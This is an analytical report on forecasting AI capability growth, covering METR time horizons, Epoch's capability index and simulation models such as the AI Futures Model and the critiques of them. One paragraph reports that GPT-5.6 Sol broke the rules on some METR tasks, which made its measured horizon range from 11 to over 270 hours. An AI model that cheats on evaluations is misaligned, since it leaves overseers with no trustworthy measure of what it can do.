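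Drug developers have to wait much longer. AlphaEvolve made molecular simulations about four times as fast at Schrödinger, which sells software for drug and materials research. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test, making the design stage four times as fast would reduce the total from ten years to eight and a half. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AI could help choose patients or detect a failing drug sooner, but doctors still have to observe patients over months or years of treatment.

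### Fast, slow and unmeasured links

Mathematics and security, the fields that have visibly sped up most, contribute little directly to AI development. The effects of other fields' progress that would help AI development most are either slow to arrive or hard for outsiders to measure.

| Link from AI progress | Has the gain arrived? | Return to AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, quickly | Unmeasured, mainly through training methods |
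| Security flaws | Yes, quickly | Slight, mainly through revenue |
| Public optimisation records | No clear change by August 2026 | Fast if it came |
| Data-centre and training software | Yes, in small steps | Fast, but the total is unmeasured |
| Chip design | Partly | Slow and unmeasured |
| Revenue and investment | Yes | Months to years, weakened by chip prices |
| Software releases | Partly | Slow, through revenue |
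| Medicine | Barely | Too slow to affect forecasts for the next few years |

A forecast for the next two years can therefore leave out medicine and most of the gains in chip design, but it has to include revenue, which is already one of the things that determine how many chips AI companies can use. The largest gap in the public evidence is in training software, where companies know how much AI has saved them but have published only a few examples.

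## Extrapolating a trend that may be speeding up

The feedback loops are hard to measure one by one, so many forecasters extend a trend in capability, which already includes whatever help AI has given to its own development. They choose a measure and a type of curve, fit the curve to past data and project it forward. Good forecasters also test the method by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to predict later data that is already known, as Farmer and Lafond did with the costs of older technologies. When the pace may be changing, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of measure and curve.

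### The time-horizon trend

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The paper makes a simple projection of when AI will reach a horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is about eight doublings short. At one doubling every 218 days, AI would reach one month 4.8 years after o1, in autumn 2029. This date is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the starting point. If o1's true horizon were twice as long, the date would be about seven months earlier, but if the doubling time were half as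 long, it would be 2.4 years earlier.

The projection from o1 implied a horizon of about three hours by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, which implied about ten hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, reports an estimate of 17.4 hours for an early version of the model, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55. Only the faster trend came close, but it had rested on six models, so a forecaster in early 2025 had some reason to prefer the longer record.

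METR later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets, and the last column of the table applies the new ones to a model that starts at 16 hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Months from 16 hours to a month-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 22 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 15 |
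| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. These revisions made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the old and new trend estimates used mostly the same models. METR has since corrected an error in its calculations, and according to Metavert, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158.

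### Tests that models have outgrown

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Longer tasks would help, but timing one person on a 1,000-hour task takes six months of full-time work.

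Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A forecaster could conclude that progress had stalled or sped up enormously, depending on which one they used.

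The forecast also depends on the chosen success rate. At 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro has a horizon of 6.4 hours. At 80 per cent, Gemini's horizon is longer, at 90 minutes compared with 70 for Claude. METR finds that the two trends are similar over the long run, so the choice affects the growth rate less than it affects the date at which AI could do a month's work reliably.

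### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years, so forecasters who need a longer trend can use the ECI. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year. If that ratio still holds, their time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's estimate of 129 days.

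Epoch AI fitted that 14-point trend to 13 record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026. In August the trend looked too steep, because it had risen to 164.5 while the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. It looked too shallow in November, when it gave 168 for the middle of the month, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend, but add that this is just one data point. Because releases are unevenly spaced, a forecaster who updates after each one will keep finding apparent changes of pace.

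A model's score can also change over time. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives that model an overall score of 166, but Epoch AI's figure in November was 169. The three-point difference equals more than two months of progress on the trend. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. It had also just changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains, but that change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

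A high ECI score doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A more basic difficulty is that whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months curves steeply upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster can make any steadily rising series straight by stretching the axis. Anyone claiming that progress is speeding up therefore needs to justify the scale on other grounds. The ECI's scale depends on an assumed relation between a model's capability and its score on each benchmark, and a similar assumption strongly affected METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic. Hours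 are a real unit, but nobody knows whether going from 500 hours to 1,000 is as hard as going from one to two.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The simplest was one straight line. Others had a break in the line or separate lines for reasoning models and older ones, and several curved upwards throughout. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date.

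A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data and measured its errors in predicting models from the next six months. It then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the end of the data. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation would change which curve predicted best. In one version, it filled in the days between record models so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress.

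On every measure except WeirdML, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and older models gave the best predictions overall, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but there was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes of pace.

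Evidence that progress has accelerated isn't evidence that it is still accelerating. Two straight lines describe a single change to a new steady pace, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that the pace will keep rising. On any one measure, several of these curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The separate lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that reasoning models were about to start a new trend.

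### An example from a 16-hour horizon

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and the next doubling takes 4 months. If every later doubling also takes 4 months, the horizon after *t* months is 16 × 2<sup>*t*/4</sup> hours. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24. The first *n* doublings then take 40(1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months. This total stays below 40 for every *n*, so the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months. The table adds two other rates of shortening.

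| Each doubling takes | Horizon after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | Never |
| 5% less time | 46 hours | 144 hours | 2,000 hours | 80 months |
| 10% less time | 47 hours | 167 hours | 6,600 hours | 40 months |
| 15% less time | 47 hours | 205 hours | 295,000 hours | 27 months |

After six months, the period Epoch AI used for its main test, the four forecasts are within 5 per cent of one another. After a year, the 10 per cent curve is 31 per cent above the constant trend, at 167 hours compared with 128. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from half its central estimate to three times it, so one such measurement would be too imprecise to distinguish the two forecasts.

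Even exact measurements over a year would do little to show whether the trend is speeding up. A constant doubling time of about 3.5 months could also explain a rise in the horizon from 16 to 167 hours in a year, and that trend would never differ from the bending curve by more than 11 per cent during the year. After another year, the constant trend would reach 1,700 hours and the bending curve 6,600. That gap would be easy to see if anyone could measure such horizons, but 1,700 hours is most of a working year, and METR's tasks become unreliable at two days.

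The 10 per cent curve stops making sense well before month 40. In month 30 it reaches 146,000 hours, or 73 years of full-time work. No expert could finish that in a career, so the horizon no longer has the meaning METR gave it. From then on each doubling takes less than a month, and METR needs one or two weeks to run an evaluation. Soon afterwards the doublings would have to come faster than any company could train and test a new model. The infinite horizon in month 40 is a sign that the formula no longer applies, so forecasters shouldn't read the date as a prediction.

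An infinite horizon is conceivable. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it would mean only that a system could finish tasks no matter how long they take people, which falls short of unlimited ability. The curve could also be accurate for a year or two and fail later.

Curves that flatten have a similar problem. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because growth has not yet slowed, and on the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

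### When compute grows more slowly

A forecaster who knows that an input will change can adjust the trend for it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for compute. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Let *g* be the growth rate of compute, *γ* the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute, and *r* the return to research. If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, the horizon eventually grows at

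*γ*(1 + *r*)*g*.

The *g* stands for training compute and the *rg* for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI, so the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, which is close to METR's original trend. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the horizon's.

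The formula works only if *γ* stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Across a 10,000-fold range of compute, a single value of *γ* explained 91 per cent of the variation within each family and benchmark. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, partly because of how Llama's developers balanced model size against training data. The test provides only modest evidence because most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

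The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. That slowdown is projected to delay a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80 per cent reliability by seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. In the 16-hour example, if compute growth halves after one year and each doubling then takes eight months, the horizon still reaches 128 hours on time but reaches 1,024 hours a year late.

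If *γ* declines with scale, and there were hints of this in the largest models, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without them.

Automated researchers could make a much larger difference, but the model leaves them out. It assumes that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so AI labour can't speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion and that their forecast holds only until one begins. The omission matters little if compute is the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu's second specification implies, but the forecast delays are too long if labour can replace experiments.

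Recent history doesn't fit strict proportionality well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that the time horizon began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, while compute costs rose no faster than before. Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly growth in newly added AI computing capacity worldwide fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. World supply is a crude stand-in for one company's research compute, but capability growth sped up when the formula gave no reason to expect it. Reasoning training was apparently a better use of the same chips, and a model that treats algorithmic progress as a smooth response to compute can't predict such a change.

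### Straight lines and bent ones

The best argument for extrapolating a straight line is that it reflects the net effect of many forces, so the forecaster doesn't need a theory of any of them. A forecaster who adjusts the line for one force has to be sure that no other force will cancel the change. Suppose slower compute growth alone would lengthen doublings from four months to eight, while AI assistance alone would double the pace of progress. The two effects would happen to cancel, so the straight line would be right, while a forecaster who considered only compute would be far too low after two years and one who considered only AI assistance would be far too high.

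Bending the trend line upwards also risks counting the feedback twice. If AI was already speeding up research when the latest models came out, the recent slope includes that speedup, and only a further increase in it would justify a steeper line.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow and return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and could not continue once it took a large share of their compute. The reasoning was sound, but there was little sign of a slowdown by November. Fable 5.2 was above the ECI trend, and METR had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible.

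METR made the opposite case in its original paper, where it expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Mythos Preview's horizon came close to that length in April 2026, and METR's autumn evidence from Anthropic fits the prediction. This is a better reason to bend the line than a slightly improved fit, because METR named a cause and said in advance roughly when it would matter. But the prediction doesn't determine how sharply to bend the line, and the table shows that two-year forecasts differ by a factor of almost 150 depending on whether each doubling time is 5 or 15 per cent shorter than the last.

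The choice of curve hardly matters for a forecast six months ahead, and few methods will do better than a line through the recent data. But it matters more than anything else in the method when the forecast is for two years ahead, and forecasters can't make that choice by fitting curves to the available data. They have to estimate how much AI will add to research and how much compute will be available to make use of that contribution.

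## Simulation models that include the feedback

A simulation calculates each period from the last, whereas a curve fitted to past scores shows where a trend will go if its causes keep acting as before. In the simulation, AI capability determines how much research people can hand over to AI. That research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms and more compute determine capability in the next period.

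The table shows a simple example with invented numbers. Without help from AI, effective compute grows tenfold a year, with compute and algorithms each contributing half the growth on a log scale. Each tenfold rise in effective compute halves the share of research work that still needs people. This doubles the labour uplift, and the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the uplift.

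| Year | Work that needs people at the start | Pace of algorithmic progress | Total rise in effective compute by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 160-fold |
| 3 | 22% | 2.1 | 6,000-fold |
| 4 | 7% | 3.7 | 1.4 million-fold |

Constant growth at the first year's rate would reach only 10,000-fold after four years. The example leaves out the rising difficulty of research, which would slow growth. Forecasters usually run such a model thousands of times with different parameter values to produce a range of dates.

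### Davidson's model and GATE

A simulation requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to do all the research, and early forecasters based theirs on the human brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, allowing for gradual improvements in algorithms. Her median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, was 2050.

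Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 kept the comparison with the brain and added the feedback. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks. An important parameter is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks and one that can do all of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a 1,000-fold gap would take three years to cross. It takes less time in the model because each newly automated task adds to research effort, which improves software according to a semi-endogenous growth equation.

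With Davidson's own settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to his model and Cotra's with what happened. Both forecasters came close on spending and on computing power per dollar, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30 per cent a year, and it rose by about 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the expected rate and 243-fold at the actual one. With newer data on compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting the growth rates thus moved the forecast by about a decade, with no change in how the model treats feedback.

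Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) sets its compute requirement in the same way and predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. It also includes the wider economy, where automation raises output and some of that output pays for more AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that economic growth in the model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Epoch AI had expected explosive growth but was surprised by how early it came in the model.

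GATE's result differs from Jones and Tonetti's weak-links calculation, in which even infinitely productive machines in all cognitive work raise output by only 19 per cent. Their calculation holds everything else fixed, whereas in GATE the extra output pays for more chips, which automate more tasks. The projected gain therefore depends heavily on whether investment can respond quickly.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

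In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, and a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". With median settings, the model's forecast was 2027 or 2028. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent weight each to a constant doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling. They then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI speeding up research before then.

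titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who works as a computational physicist, examined the equations and code in mid-2025 and objected most strongly to the shrinking doublings. As in the previous section's example, their total length is finite, here 45 months. The curve therefore becomes infinite on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shortening. The starting horizon and the target have no effect on it.

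When each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, the choice of target has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while another thought it would need ten years. With shrinking doubling times, AI reaches the shorter horizon after 29 months and the longer one, 80 times as long, less than eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be 28 months. When another critic cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median date of 2035.

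In the version titotal examined, every run also used the same 10 per cent rate and 15-minute start, so the published ranges left out some of the most important uncertainty. The forecasters projected forward from their estimates of the present horizon and doubling time instead of fitting their curve to METR's historical record. If progress in 2024 was only a temporary burst, the whole forecast would be too early.

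titotal also found that one argument for the bending curve pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, with a delay of perhaps seven months for GPT-4 and one month for later models. Suppose two models came out 24 months apart with these delays. The company then finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates imply.

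The AI Futures Project conceded this point and dropped the argument. It also agreed that a graph it had publicised did not show a typical run of the model, and that one of its benchmark forecasts conflicted with its forecast of time horizons. It paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, treated the rate of shortening as uncertain in a later version.

The group still expects the trend to bend upwards, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. That is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should be 10 per cent shorter than the one before.

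### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, simulates AI research in three stages. The same equations apply to all three, but different parts of the feedback matter most in each.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and guess what horizon an automated coder would need. The model then adjusts the date for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that later doublings of the horizon are easier.

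Faster coding lets a company set up more experiments, but the company still has to choose the right ones and interpret the results. The second stage covers this research judgement, which the group calls taste. AI systems first replace the researchers with the weakest judgement, so average judgement rises slowly, then faster once AI outperforms most of the staff. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, when a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

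In the last stage, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. Coding matters less and less, because compute limits the number of experiments. Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on whether judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take 50 per cent more research effort. If better judgement gets 60 per cent more out of each experiment, the next doubling takes 6 per cent less time. If it gets only 40 per cent more, the doubling takes 7 per cent longer. Some runs reach superintelligence within months, while others stall until the company gets more compute.

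The model gives a 43 per cent chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. In the published forecasts, Lifland used judgement to raise this to 60 per cent, partly because the model doesn't include automated chip design or chip production. Lifland also moved the median date for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

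The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Changing one of these guesses, how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### METR's eight-parameter model

That sensitivity was one reason for a simpler version. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it doesn't use the time horizon at all. Let *S* be software efficiency, *C* compute, *L* human labour and *f* the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Software efficiency grows each year by

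(*L*/(1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup>*C*<sup>ζ</sup>*S*<sup>1 − β</sup>.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half of them, people have twice as much time for each of the others, so their labour counts double. The exponents α and ζ give the effects of labour and compute, and β measures how quickly software becomes harder to improve (1 − β is φ in Jones's model). The automated share depends in turn on effective compute, *CS*:

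*f* = 1/(1 + (*E*/*CS*)<sup>*v*</sup>).

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly the share rises. Better algorithms raise *CS*, which raises *f*, and people then improve the algorithms faster. The table gives the ranges from which the model draws its main parameters.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
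| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's weight in research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined effect of labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Rising difficulty of software progress, β | 0.3–1 |

In the model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. At a mid-range automation speed, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation requires about 490,000 times as much effective compute, which would take five years at that rate. The model's median date for reaching 99 per cent is late 2032, partly because it assumes that staff and compute grow more slowly from 2029. By 2035, software in most runs is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as today's, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

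The feedback contributes little to these figures because labour has a small exponent, about 0.21 in the middle of its range. Raising the automated share from 37.5 to 99 per cent multiplies labour on the remaining tasks by 62.5 but speeds up research only 2.4-fold. Most of the rise in output comes from assumed growth in compute and staff.

The parameter ranges also rule out self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier sections' terms, the total elasticity can't exceed (1 − β) + *v*α. Even with the most favourable value of every parameter, this is 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93, just below the threshold of 1. Kwa excluded such acceleration deliberately, to find out whether conservative assumptions would still produce very powerful AI. They do, which suggests that large changes in the 2030s don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but the model can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

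METR found that the date depends mostly on β and on the speed of automation. The weight given to labour hardly matters, because compute and effective labour both grow fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. However, Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model are closely related, so their agreement supports this conclusion less than agreement between independent models would. Kwa also couldn't test the model by hindcasting, because AI did so little research before 2025 that there is almost no past feedback to predict.

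### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since *AI 2027*. Except in the last row, the dates are median forecasts for when an automated coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo is the group's most bullish forecaster.

| Update | Main reason | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
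| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | New ways to place the milestone | Little change | Little change |
| November 2026 | METR's findings at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same |

In December 2025 the new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one. This was due more to changes in the model than to new evidence. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo thought intuitively that the automated coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and moved his forecast later.

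In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates closer to the present. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland put it at 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

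A plain exponential trend shows the size of these changes. Opus 4.6 had an 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes. From there, reaching three years of work takes 12.3 more doublings, or 68 months at the old rate, while reaching one year takes 10.7 doublings, or 43 months at the new rate. About 9 of the 25 months saved come from the lower requirement, which is based on an impression of one model rather than a measurement. Even at the new rate, the trend alone would not reach one year of work until late 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date depends on AI's help with research and on doublings becoming easier.

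In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the group's scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo (2026) noted that full coding automation would arrive in 2028 if progress continued at that rate.

In August the group stopped relying on the time horizon alone, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of this forecast, the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The table shows how many months this takes with those and other values.

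| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Kokotajlo's estimates give 21 months, or spring 2028. The published evidence rules out little of the rest of the table. METR's second trial found gains near the low end, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. The target is less doubtful than a time horizon, because doubling it adds only about one doubling time.

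Kokotajlo also estimated the milestone's date from AI company revenue, and found it encouraging that coding uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

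In August, the group began simulating training runs, which slowed the model's later stages and made very fast explosions in AI capability less likely. The group had assumed that a better algorithm immediately makes AI more capable, but a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits.

### Filtering the simulated paths

In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

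Lifland and colleagues made a new forecast without rebuilding the model, by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new evidence. If Kokotajlo had run 10,000 simulations, fewer than 400 would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The remaining runs tend to have parameters that make AI more useful or its judgement better, so their forecast dates also tend to be earlier. This method is a simple form of Bayesian updating. It requires no theory of which parameter was wrong, but it can only select among paths that the old model could produce.

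In the median surviving run, AI reaches the level of a superhuman researcher in February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold by May 2026, the dates were later. The typical run that survived the first filter was therefore accelerating very sharply, from a speed-up of less than 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November.

They also made several simpler projections, most of which leave out any further feedback.

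| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point, straight-line growth | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on which tasks AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
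| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Cotra reached a similar conclusion by simple extrapolation. If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would follow within a year.

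The agreement between the methods in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's assessment or on other data from Anthropic. An error there would shift several dates together. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), relays the group's own caution about this. Outsiders can use a published curve to check that Anthropic's scores have been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. There is much less public evidence that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, so the figure of 1.7 is also less well supported.

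If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the logarithm of the overall speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for that speed-up implies an AI contribution of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. A filter set at 1.2 would keep very different runs from one set at 2.4.

In the median case among the surviving runs, AI already had the research judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research give this some support, because Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research judgement in tasks with checkable answers. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its own researchers. If Anthropic is right, the simulation model may be producing the correct speed-up for the wrong reason, which would make its next predictions less reliable.

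### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to but below the automated-coder level.

That would fit the history of the revisions. In December 2025 the group moved its dates later mainly because it lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before full automation. The November evidence contradicts that lower estimate. titotal's objections to the earlier model were sound, but we don't yet know whether that model, though badly justified, gave a better date than its replacement.

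METR's simpler model has the same problem. At its growth rates, AI must make software progress a little over twice as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. AI would have to do about 97 per cent of research tasks for that if labour's exponent is in the middle of its range, and about 90 per cent if it is at the top. With the model's fastest settings, AI does only about 80 per cent by November 2026. Either labour matters more than it does in the model, as in Cotra's calculation with an exponent of 0.5, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

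Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers the second explanation likely. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that more compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the number Lifland and colleagues used to filter their runs is too high.

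Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from AI research to other fields. In the AI Futures Model, AI that surpasses experts in every field is a further milestone of AI research. Many people who expect slower progress think this step requires data from other fields, which automated researchers can't produce on their own. METR's report covers only AI research, so it isn't evidence against this view. This distinction between narrow and broad capabilities makes the forecast for all cognitive work much less secure than the one for AI researchers.

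Naam questions the time horizons behind these forecasts. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research work, and 114 times as long as Google's. A 111-fold gap is almost seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months per doubling. This counts against using the scenario's horizons to predict when real research will be automated. It matters less for the group's forecasts since August, which give more weight to coding uplift.

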